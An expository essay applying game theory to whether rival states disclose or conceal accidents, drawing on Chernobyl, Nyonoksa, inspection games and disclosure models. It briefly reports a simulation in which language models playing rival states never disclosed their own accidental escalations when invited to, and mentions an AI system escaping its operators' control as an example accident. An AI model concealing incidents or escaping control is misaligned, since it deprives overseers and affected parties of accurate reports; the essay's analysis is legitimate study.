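# Game-theoretic models of how rival states disclose or conceal accidents

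## What a state weighs after an accident its rival may not have seen

A government that learns of a dangerous accident in one of its reactors, laboratories or data centers has to decide whether to tell a rival government that may not have noticed. A warning can prevent harm and keep the rival from mistaking the accident for an attack. It can also bring sanctions and blame, and reveal information the rival would otherwise have had to spy for. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several models that bear on this decision. Economists built many of them to explain why companies publish or hide bad news, so applying them to governments relies on an analogy that holds better in some places than in others. The choice became a practical matter for AI when the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a communication channel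 for AI incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 is a useful case because its timing is well documented. The Soviet Union issued its first brief notice on April 28, two days after the accident, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. By then neighboring countries had worked out most of what had happened. Radiation began to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations on April 27, and at about 10 a.m. the next day the authorities in Stockholm learned that employees leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant had set off its gate monitors. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what followed. Sweden's defense research institute, which ran a network of air samplers designed to verify nuclear test bans, analyzed a fresh Stockholm filter shortly after noon. The ratios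 between radioactive isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. Within about three hours of the Forsmark report, wind data had ruled out every Swedish reactor and left a handful of Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

Moscow announced the accident at 9 that evening. Until then, the Soviet authorities had denied knowing of any problem, according to Swedish embassy officials cited in the newspaper report *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. A White House spokesman said that the United States, Moscow's main rival, had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels either (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*).

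### The basic game

Call the state that has had the accident, or may have had one, A, and the rival it could warn B. The game runs in this order:

1. An accident happens in A with probability q. Its severity is s, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (worst).
2. A learns whether there was an accident and how bad it is. B knows only q.
3. A warns B or stays silent.
4. If A has had an accident and stays silent, B finds out anyway with probability d.
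5. B revises its belief and responds. It may take precautions, offer help, impose sanctions or put its forces on alert.

The severity, s, also measures how much A loses when B believes the accident is that bad. If B catches A concealing an accident, A loses s plus a penalty, F.

| What happens after an accident | What A loses |
|---|---|
| A warns | s |
| A stays silent and B finds out | s + F |
| A stays silent and B does not find out | s times the probability B still gives to an accident |

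The probability of detection abroad, d, was high at Chernobyl because radioactive clouds cross borders and Sweden had instruments that could detect them. A failed experiment inside a closed laboratory, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control for a few hours, may leave no trace abroad.

The table leaves out what A gains by warning B. A warning lets B take precautions, which can also benefit A. Once Sweden knew, it kept dairy cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated, told travelers to stay at least 100 km from the plant, and advised masks and gloves for workers changing the air filters of large buildings. A warning on April 26 would have reached Stockholm before the contaminated air did. A benefits from such precautions only to the extent that B's losses also hurt A, for example through claims for damages or a pathogen that returns across the border. B may also know something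 useful and offer help.

The other gain from disclosure is that B does not mistake the accident for an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the rival states and the software sometimes escalated a move by accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of 21 games, on 46 turns in all. Each time, the model whose move had been escalated was told privately that it was an accident, and the prompt invited it to consider telling the other side. None did so explicitly, and the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. Language models are poor stand-ins for governments, so this is weak evidence about how often governments would keep quiet. The finding about misreading applies to governments more readily, because B sees the escalation but not the fault that caused it.

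The state weighs these gains against the losses combined in s. Sanctions are the most obvious loss. The state also faces blame, which comes quickly. On the day of the Soviet announcement, American nuclear experts were already telling reporters that the plant probably lacked a containment structure, and Tass, the official Soviet news agency, was responding that the United States had reported 2,300 accidents and faults of its own. The state also loses bargaining power if the accident has halted a program that B feared, because B can then wait or ask for more at less risk.

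Disclosing an accident can give away secrets, a kind of loss that economists have studied closely in companies. Darrough (1993) modeled two competing firms deciding whether to reveal private information, and used the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a firm suffers when a competitor uses what it disclosed. Whether a firm gains by sharing or hiding depends on how the firms compete and what kind of information they hold. In *Why Isn't the Accident Information Shared?* (2008), firms could all reduce the number and cost of accidents by telling each other about past ones, but they then compete in the same market. The position of two states racing to build the same technology is analogous, because a useful warning about a failure has to describe the thing that failed.

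Suppose for now that B suspects nothing when A is silent. A then loses s if it warns and d × (s + F) on average if it stays silent, so it prefers silence whenever F is smaller than s(1 − d)/d. For an accident with s = 0.6, if B has an even chance of finding out, F must exceed 0.6 before A prefers to warn. If B has only a one-in-ten chance, F must exceed 5.4, which is nine times s. Help that goes only to states that warn lowers these thresholds. If it is worth 0.1 to A, the even-chance threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4. For any fixed d and F, A most wants to hide bad accidents, though in practice these are often harder to hide. The numbers here and below are illustrations, and nobody has measured F for a real pair of rivals.

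### What B makes of silence

B will usually suspect something. A has private information, meaning that it knows a fact relevant to both sides that B does not, and B is aware of this. John Harsanyi showed in three papers of 1967 and 1968 how to analyze such games: treat the hidden fact as the outcome of a lottery whose odds both players know. In the accident game the odds are q. (A real B would have to guess at q, and A might not know what B had guessed.)

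A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it could face, such as "warn if the accident is severe, otherwise say nothing". A belief is the probability a player gives to something it cannot see. After observing what A did, B uses A's strategy and Bayes' rule to update its belief.

In this example, q is 0.1, states that have had an accident stay silent half the time, and states without one always stay silent. Of 1,000 states in A's position, 100 have had an accident, and 50 of those say nothing. The other 900 also say nothing. So 50 of the 950 silent states are hiding an accident, and if A is silent, B's belief that A has had an accident falls from 10% to 50/950, or about 5%. If B also has an even chance of discovering a hidden accident and has discovered none, only 25 of the 925 remaining states are hiding one, and B's belief falls to 2.7%.

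What B can infer from silence depends on A's strategy. If states never warned after an accident, silence would leave B's estimate of the chance of an accident at 10%, but if they always warned, silence would prove that nothing had happened. B therefore cannot interpret silence without some belief about what A would do after an accident, and A has to predict B's interpretation when deciding whether to warn.

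An equilibrium resolves this circularity. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither state gains by changing its strategy alone, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The half-silent states in the example will mix warning and silence only if both bring the same expected loss. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the loss from warning is 0.6. The expected loss from silence is 0.5 × (0.6 + F) for the times when B finds out, plus 0.5 × 0.027 × 0.6 for the mild suspicion that remains when B does not. The two are equal at F ≈ 0.58. Every state with an accident warns if F is above 0.6 and hides the accident if F is below about 0.57.

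That range is narrow because B's suspicion is so slight that it hardly hurts A. If B started from q = 0.5, silence would look much worse, and states would stop hiding every accident once F passed 0.4. Suspicion can therefore partly replace punishment. How far it can do so, and whether it could make states disclose every accident through the reasoning economists call unraveling, depends on what A can prove.

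A warning also changes B's belief, sometimes by more than A would like. The Soviet announcement was short and gave no casualty figures, but Moscow had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident. Western diplomats reasoned from that fact alone, and one told Christensen that the statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high". In the game's terms, they took the Soviet strategy to be "warn only when s is very high". They were right that the accident was grave, but they overestimated the deaths at that date. According to BTA, the accident itself had killed two people, and 28 plant workers and firefighters with high radiation doses had died by the end of the year. A state that almost never warns can expect its rivals to read each warning as a sign of catastrophe, which gives it another reason to keep quiet about small accidents.

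### Proof, talk and costly acts

So far we have assumed that warnings are true. Whether B should believe a warning depends on what accompanies it, which is also the main difference between models of communication.

Verifiable disclosure is a message backed by evidence that B can check. A can withhold the evidence, but it cannot lie. Eliaz and Forges (2012), in *Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents*, study an informed party who privately chooses what verifiable information to show each of two others. In the class of games they consider, if that party can commit in advance, it does best by telling one of them everything and the other nothing. The result concerns abstract players, but A also chooses whom to warn, and could brief an ally without telling B. For a nuclear accident, the evidence might be the isotopes released and the time of release, which B can compare with what its own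 filters collected. A state that has had no accident is in a worse position, because an absence is hard to document. It seldom has any evidence to show, so it remains among the silent 950 and shares the suspicion that falls on them.

Cheap talk is a message that carries no direct penalty for the sender and that B cannot check, so A is free to lie. The denials that Swedish diplomats heard in Moscow on April 28 were close to cheap talk. The diplomats could not inspect Soviet reactors, and the speaker faced no immediate penalty for saying "we know of no problem." (The officials who said it may not have known of one themselves.) A can also lie by admitting an accident but understating it, or by calling a deliberate attack an accident. Because an attacker could claim an accident, an honest "that was unintended" is hard to believe in a crisis.

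A costly signal is an action that B can see and that would be too damaging for a state to take if its message were false. If A says that a missile launch was a malfunction and grounds the rest of its missile force while it investigates, an honest A loses some readiness for a few weeks, while an A that was planning an attack could lose the war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a signaling game between two states competing over powerful AI, adapted from earlier models of crisis signaling by Fearon and Powell. State A wants to persuade State B that it would not abuse a decisive lead, since B might otherwise start a preventive conflict. A's payoff from exploiting the lead depends in part on the signal it sent beforehand, so B has reason to take a signal seriously if it makes later abuse less profitable. The game concerns intentions and includes no accident, so applying it to accident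 warnings is an analogy.

### Why warning stays voluntary under a treaty

A treaty requires states to warn others of some nuclear accidents, but a model can still treat the warning as a free choice when the accident would not affect B. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear oversight body, adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) in Vienna five months after Chernobyl. Under it, a state "shall" notify others "forthwith" of an accident and its nature, time and location, and must promptly supply details such as the cause and the make-up of the release. This duty covers only accidents whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. For all other nuclear accidents, notification is voluntary by design, and the text uses "may" instead of "shall".

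According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, Italy and Saudi Arabia declared that states should have to report every accident, even one with no effects abroad. India called the treaty defective because it did not oblige nuclear-weapon states to report accidents with weapons. Egypt and Sri Lanka noted that China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised "on a voluntary basis" to report accidents outside the treaty's scope that might have radiological effects across borders.

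Even the mandatory part of the treaty gives B no guaranteed way to take A to court. The treaty sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, but lets any state opt out of both. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all opted out when they signed, and the Treaty Database still lists their declarations, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. B would also need A's agreement to reach the court by any other route, because every state in an ICJ case must have consented to the court's jurisdiction in some form, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985.

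If B did win a judgment and A ignored it, B could ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. According to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026), the Council has never enforced an ICJ judgment and most likely never will. Any of its five permanent members can veto an attempt. The United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding compliance with the judgment in Nicaragua's case against it (Security Council Report, *S/18428*).

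A treaty can still be useful. Garay and colleagues also find that compliance with the court's judgments remains strong, so states often obey even when nobody can force them to. A regulator can make Darrough's companies disclose information they would rather hide, but a treaty between great powers has to work by changing the payoffs. It can raise F, because a state caught hiding an accident has also broken its word, and it can raise d if it includes shared monitoring.

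## Inspection games and the first duty to warn a rival (1960s to 1971)

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s gave game theorists a reason to study d, the chance that B finds out what A is hiding. Seismometers could record an underground nuclear test from abroad, but small earthquakes left similar traces, and the Soviet Union would accept only a few inspection visits a year. An inspector therefore had to choose which tremors to investigate on site. Dresher (1962) treated this choice as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events, such as weapons leaving a factory or seismic events under a test ban.

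The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel later generalized the game. In the version that his *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) attributes to Dresher, the inspected state can count the inspector's visits and chooses when to cheat. Suppose there are two suspicious events and one inspection, and the state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. The inspector should visit the first event with probability 1/3, and visit the second if it hasn't used its inspection. If it always visited the first event, the state could cheat safely at the second. With one inspection for ten events, the probability of visiting the first falls to 1/11.

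Von Stengel's version allows several violations of different value. An inspector would not know how many violations had already succeeded, but the inspector's best rate does not depend on that number. Similarly, B would not know how many accidents A had already hidden. Dresher's states conceal treaty violations, however, so applying his game to accidents is an analogy.

### How large a penalty must be

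Dresher took the penalty as given. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, founded an economic approach to crime in which the penalty is something a government can choose. An offender compares the gain from an offense with the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A state that hides an accident makes the same comparison, as in the basic game. If undetected silence costs A nothing, A reports when

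s ≤ d(s + F).

The penalty must therefore be at least s times the odds against detection, (1 − d)/d. For the worst possible accident, with s = 1, this gives:

| Detection probability (d) | Smallest penalty (F) that makes A report |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

By the same condition, the most serious accident that A will report for a given penalty has severity s = dF/(1 − d). With F = 1 and d = 0.2, A reports accidents up to a severity of 0.25 and hides any that are worse.

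B can thus make up for a lower chance of detection with a harsher penalty. A detection probability of 0.2 with a penalty of 4 deters A as well as a probability of 0.1 with a penalty of 9, since A's average loss from silence is 1 in both cases. If monitoring is expensive and threats are cheap, B would save money by monitoring less and threatening more. Taken to its limit, the argument would justify an enormous penalty with almost no monitoring. It weakens if A's leaders like taking risks, because a higher chance of getting caught deters risk-takers more than a harsher punishment does. It also needs a penalty that B could impose, and a loss 99 times as large as the worst accident's is hard to imagine outside a war.

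### When the rival decides whether to look

So far d has been fixed, but B decides how hard to look, and it will not monitor if it expects to find nothing. The simplest inspection game therefore treats monitoring as B's choice. Suppose that A has had the worst kind of accident, that monitoring lowers B's payoff by k = 1, and that monitoring always uncovers a concealment. Uncovering one gains B g = 5, because B can then avert a harm to itself of that size. The two states choose at the same time.

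| | B monitors | B does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 1, B loses 0 |
| A conceals | A loses 1 + F, B loses 1 | A loses 0, B loses 5 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If A always reports, B stops monitoring, so A starts concealing, and B then wants to monitor again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each state chooses with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. B is indifferent when its cost of monitoring equals the harm it expects from not monitoring, so A conceals with probability k/g = 0.2. A is indifferent when its expected loss is the same whether it reports or conceals, so B monitors with probability s/(s + F), which is also 0.2 when F = 4.

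If the penalty rose from 4 to 9 and B still monitored one time in five, A would lose 2 on average by concealing, so it would always report. B would then have nothing to find and would monitor less, until A was tempted to conceal again. In the new equilibrium, B monitors one time in ten and A conceals one time in five, as often as before. Because B monitors less, the share of accidents that stay hidden for good rises from 16% to 18%.

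The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he argued that deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a problem of probability, whereas deciding whether to speed past a possible police patrol is a game against someone who is also thinking. He called confusing the two the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In a game with only a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behavior. Tsebelis applied this reasoning to states, using the example of international economic sanctions, but not to hidden accidents. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he concluded that anyone who wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police. In the accident game, that means making monitoring easier or more useful for B. If k falls from 1 to 0.5, concealment falls from 20% to 10%.

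The result holds even though governments do not decide at random whether to report accidents. Suppose that severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that B cannot see it, and that catching any concealment is worth 5 to B. At any given monitoring rate, A reports accidents below some severity and hides those above it. In equilibrium, A hides the worst fifth whether the penalty F is 4 or 9. B monitors just often enough to keep the cutoff at 0.8, which is about 17% of the time when F = 4 and 8% when F = 9. Because A's choice depends on a severity B cannot see, it looks random to B.

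The example also assumed that B knows there has been an accident. If B gives an accident only probability q, the harm it can expect to avert is smaller, and A conceals with probability k/(qg). At q = 0.5 that doubles concealment to 40%. Below q = 0.2, monitoring never pays for itself and A can conceal every time. This may be the usual position between rivals, since serious accidents are rare and B has no particular reason to think that one happened last week. (What B should conclude from A's silence is a separate problem.)

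Tsebelis's result also depends on the penalty having no effect on B's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading, partly because the payoffs are not independent. The objection matters for rival states because a penalty on A is often a gain for B. If A has to make a concession worth 5 to B when caught, B's gain from catching a concealment rises from 5 to 10, and concealment falls from 20% to 10%. A penalty that hurts A without helping B, such as damage to A's reputation in third countries, does not change B's incentive to monitor.

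### Announcing the monitoring rate in advance

Michael Maschler, an Israeli game theorist, had found a way out of this trap more than twenty years before Tsebelis described it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied a player who has promised to perform a duty and another who may check. The inspector can move first by announcing how often it will inspect, because the other player cannot openly threaten to break its promise.

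Suppose B commits to monitoring 20% of the time, with F = 4, and A believes it. A now expects the same loss whether it reports or conceals. If B adds one percentage point, A does strictly better by reporting, so it always reports. B then suffers no hidden accidents and its only loss comes from monitoring, so its expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.2. A is no worse off than before. Raising the penalty now helps too, because B can commit to a lower rate. With F = 9, it needs to monitor only about 10% of the time, and its expected loss falls to 0.1.

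Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides, with odds the inspected side can verify, whether an inspection takes place. Such a device is necessary because once B expects A to report every accident, B is tempted to skip the monitoring and save the cost. Von Stengel also shows that when inspections are scarce, the inspected side complies only while some remain, and violates as often as it can once it has counted the last one.

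Maschler's solution, in which B commits to an announced monitoring rate, works only if B would rather receive a report than catch a concealment. In the example B prefers a report because a hidden accident harms it. Suppose instead that concealment does B no harm and that catching A is worth 5 to B, perhaps because the exposure embarrasses a rival. At a monitoring rate of 20%, B then loses 0.2 on average if A reports and gains 0.8 if A conceals. B would do best to announce a rate slightly below 20%, so that A conceals every time and B regularly catches it.

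Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) conclude in their survey *Inspection games* that this kind of leadership applies naturally to inspection. That seems right for treaty inspectors with a published schedule. It is harder to apply to a rival's intelligence service, because the service cannot announce how often it looks inside a foreign laboratory or prove that it does. The best approximation is equipment that runs whether or not anyone expects to find something. Sweden's air filters ran this way in 1986, on Swedish soil where the Soviet Union could not switch them off.

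Monitoring equipment on A's territory is less dependable. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Within days, several radiation monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. The station operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Western arms-control experts suspected that Russia was hiding the composition of the release, which could have revealed what kind of weapon it was testing. The stations later started sending data again, but it is still unclear whether the outage was deliberate.

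If the outage was deliberate, Russia was lowering d, its rival's chance of detection, after the accident, which none of the games above allows. If a state can cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 1 to 9. But an outage is visible, so it can also expose the state by prompting questions that ordinary silence would not.

### How people play the game

Experimenters have tested Tsebelis's prediction in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became citizens, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors, who could spend 5 points to check a citizen and earned 10 if they caught a thief. A theft gave the thief 5 points and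 took 10 from the victim. Each person made 30 decisions, 15 with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25. The penalty rose halfway through one experiment and fell halfway through the other.

| | Equilibrium prediction | Penalty rises halfway | Penalty falls halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
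| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the rounds. Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Citizens also stole less, contrary to the theory. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who learned from experience, and the simulations came closest to the human results when about half of each decision was random. They interpret this as evidence that punishment deters people because people are not clever enough to play the equilibrium.

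Changing the inspectors' rewards also produced results that only partly matched the theory. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime* (Rauhut, 2015) reports an experiment with 200 participants in which paying inspectors more reduced theft, as the theory predicts. But the inspectors also responded to their own incentives by inspecting more, although in equilibrium only the thieves should have reacted.

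Governments have advisers and time to think, but they rarely face serious accidents, so they have few chances to learn how often a rival checks. Their behavior is probably further from equilibrium than that of students who play thirty rounds. If so, a heavier penalty would deter some concealment, though less than Becker's calculation suggests.

The experiments also bear on whether B should punish silence or reward warnings. According to *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard analysis of the inspection game predicts that fines deter noncompliance, while bonuses for compliance encourage noncompliance. In the accident game, if B has to pay a bonus of 1 whenever it monitors and finds that A has reported honestly, monitoring becomes less attractive to B, and A's equilibrium rate of concealment rises from 20% to 33%.

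In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) found rewards more useful when the same two people played repeatedly. An employee chose whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose whether to inspect. A single round has an equilibrium in which employees shirk 75% of the time. In the repeated game without extra sanctions or rewards, employees shirked about 46% of the time and employers inspected 70% of the time. Nosenzo and colleagues then let some employers spend up to 5 points after each round to take three times that amount from the employee, and let others spend up to 5 points to give the employee three times that amount.

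When employers could use rewards or sanctions only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either one. When they could use them without inspecting, rewards cut shirking to 15%, while sanctions worked no better than before. Employers who had both powers relied mainly on rewards.

A warning from A resembles the case where rewards worked best, because B can see a warning without monitoring A. B might reward it with technical help that is worth more to A than it costs B to provide. The parallel is loose because the laboratory employers had authority over their employees, while B has none over A.

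### Who would impose the penalty

In Becker's model, a court imposes the punishment. Between great powers, B has to detect, judge and punish the concealment. No international court can force a permanent member of the Security Council to pay, so F is whatever B and others choose to do to A.

Punishing A usually hurts B too. Trade restrictions harm B's own companies, and suspending talks on other subjects gives up whatever B hoped to get from them. Once B discovers a concealment, punishment cannot undo it, so a B that thinks only of the present would rather not punish A, and A can foresee this. Nosenzo and colleagues make the same point about the employers in their experiment. Selfish employers would never pay to sanction anyone after the fact, so the threat should not change behavior. But participants did pay, in repeated dealings where a reputation for punishing could be useful. F may therefore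 consist mostly of lost future cooperation, though it may also include sanctions that B already wanted to impose and can now use the concealment to excuse.

If neither is available, F is zero and the reporting condition becomes s ≤ ds, so A reports only if detection is certain. By this reasoning, a duty to warn without inspection or a penalty should have no effect.

### The 1971 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless agreed to such a duty. On September 30, 1971, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they signed an agreement on accidents in Washington, and it took effect the same day. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists the dangers behind it: technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorized action, any of which might start a nuclear war despite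 elaborate precautions. Its first four articles contain the main obligations:

1. Each side will maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, as it considers necessary.
2. Each side will immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon will try to make it harmless or destroy it.
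3. Each side will immediately notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when this could create a risk of nuclear war between them.
4. Each side will give advance notice of planned missile launches that will extend beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

The agreement provides no inspections to check whether a side has withheld a warning, and no penalty if it has. The parties send urgent messages over the hot line between their capitals and promise to consult on questions that arise.

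The inspection game would predict silence only if A lost nothing from a hidden accident beyond s and F. Article 2 covers incidents in which silence endangers A itself. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near an American base, the United States would have detected it at once and might have taken it for the start of an attack. Suppose that A loses 1 by reporting, and that silence carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a war in which A would lose 1,000. A's average loss from silence is then 10, even if B imposes no penalty. With d close to 1 and a loss this large, A wants to warn even without a treaty. The treaty adds an agreed message and a ready channel for sending it.

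An American accident three years earlier shows the kind of event the negotiators had reason to fear. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, which had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had there been one, the United States could have lost contact with the early-warning station and mistaken its own accident for a Soviet attack.

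Article 3 addresses this sort of confusion by requiring a state that has seen something alarming to warn its rival. The warning may reveal a weakness in the state's own sensors, but it gives the rival a chance to explain. Article 4 is the easiest of the four to check, because the other side can compare each announced launch with what its radars and satellites observe. Routine notices also make an unannounced launch stand out, which gives a state more reason to explain one. Article 1 leaves each side to judge its own safeguards, and the other side cannot see whether they have improved.

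The trigger in Article 2 leaves out most dangerous accidents because it requires both a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of war. A reactor fire or an escaped pathogen meets neither condition, however many people it kills, and neither Chernobyl nor Nyonoksa involved the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon. Under Article 5, a party "may" inform the other of other unexplained nuclear incidents, but it has no duty to. Even when a detonation is possible, the state that had the accident is normally the first to judge whether it could lead to war. If it decides that the rival has not noticed and is unlikely to, it can conclude that there is no risk of war and so no duty to warn.

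## Why silence should reveal the accident (1980 to 1981)

In the inspection games, only detection and punishment make a state report an accident. Around 1980, economists studying sellers and buyers found that buyers' suspicion of a silent seller can also lead the seller to disclose, with no inspector and no penalty. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) gave an early version of this argument, applied to company takeovers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalized it to a single seller who knows a product's quality. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved it for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. None of the three works deals with governments, so applying this result, which economists call unraveling, to rival states is an analogy.

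Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make any true statement, but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards. If a box has no label, a buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more.

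Grossman asked whether the law must make sellers disclose what they know or only stop them from lying. A ban on lying is enough for facts that are easy to state and check. He assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, which gives the seller the strongest reason to hide something.

### The same reasoning for state A

Suppose B knows that A has had an accident but not how severe it was. Severity, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and A can always prove the true s at no cost. To isolate the effect of suspicion, assume that B cannot find out by itself (d = 0) and that there is no penalty for concealment (F = 0). A's loss equals the severity that B believes the accident had.

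If every state kept quiet, B would assume that a silent state had had an accident of average severity, 0.5. Any state with a milder accident would then do better to prove it, so B would infer from silence that the accident was worse than average.

| B reads silence as | States that prefer to prove their severity | States still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | s below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | s below 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
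| 0.875 | s below 0.875 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | s below 0.9375 | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 1 (the limit) | s below 1 | only s = 1 |

Both governments can work through all the steps in advance, so a state with s = 0.9 proves this value at once because it knows it would lose 1 by staying silent.

Milgrom's proof does without the steps. Write b(s) for the severity that B believes after hearing whatever a state with severity s chooses to say. Since each state can prove its exact severity, none will put up with a belief that is worse than the truth:

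b(s) ≤ s for every s.

B updates by Bayes' rule, so the average of its belief b(s) must equal the average of the true state s. If B never thinks a state is worse than it is, it cannot think any state is better than it is either, because the two averages would then differ. So b(s) = s for every state, and B learns the truth about every accident.

The proof also shows that unraveling hurts governments whose accidents are worse than average. A government that has just had an accident of 0.9 would be much better off if its accident were taken for an average one. A government that does not yet know how bad its next accident will be loses nothing on average, because A's average loss is 0.5 whether every state discloses or none can.

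### Vague statements that are true

A government can usually choose something between full details and complete silence. It can say that an accident was "limited" or that radiation stayed "below dangerous levels", which may be true but give B little information. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the informed side may make any true statement, however vague, and the proof above covers such statements too.

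If A says its accident was no worse than 0.6, B should assume it was exactly 0.6, because a state whose accident was 0.5 would have said "no worse than 0.5". If A says the severity was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, B should conclude that it was 0.7. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". Customers apply a mild form of it when they read that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard and assume that it does not exceed the standard by much.

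The first Soviet notice about Chernobyl was a vague statement of this kind, since it gave no casualty figures. In Grossman's model, a government that knew of only two deaths would have said so immediately, to keep others from assuming many more. But the model depends on others being able to check such a claim, and nobody in the West could have checked the number.

### What the result assumes

Unraveling rests on five assumptions, and rival states satisfy some of them much better than others.

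1. B knows that A has evidence. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's customer can even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." Rivals come close to this once B has detected something, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. Before that, a silent state may simply have nothing to report.
2. Disclosure is free, so that A loses only what B's belief costs it. This often fails, because a useful warning can give away secrets.
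3. A cannot forge the evidence. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. The isotope ratios from a reactor accident are like the diamond. A casualty list from a closed city or an activity log from an AI laboratory is weaker evidence if A wrote it and B cannot inspect the original.
4. A always wants B to believe that the accident was milder. This usually holds when A fears sanctions and blame. It can fail when A wants emergency aid, or when some other audience is listening.
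5. B reasons skeptically, by assuming the worst that A's statement allows, and acts accordingly. Experimenters have tested this assumption in the laboratory.

If the analogy holds, Grossman's conclusion about the law carries over to treaties, so a notification regime might achieve more by making evidence checkable than by repeating the duty to report. If the states agreed on which records to keep, for example, B would know that evidence exists, and that evidence would be harder to forge.

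Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can verify. The seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer can later observe, such as a breakdown. Buyers infer that a seller who offers less than full cover is trying to mislead them. A state that cannot prove how mild its accident was could similarly promise to pay for any harm that turns up in B. The promise would be worth less than a shop's warranty, since no court can reliably make a great power pay.

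### More general conditions

Later theorists asked how much of this B needs. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out the facts. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and what the parties want, a single interested party may be enough. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding more parties does not generally solve the problem.

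So B may not need a second source if it is skeptical and knows what A is trying to avoid. A less capable government cannot count on several sources to make up for its credulity, particularly if they all want to hide the same thing. For example, three allies of A with a shared interest in its reactor program could all keep quiet.

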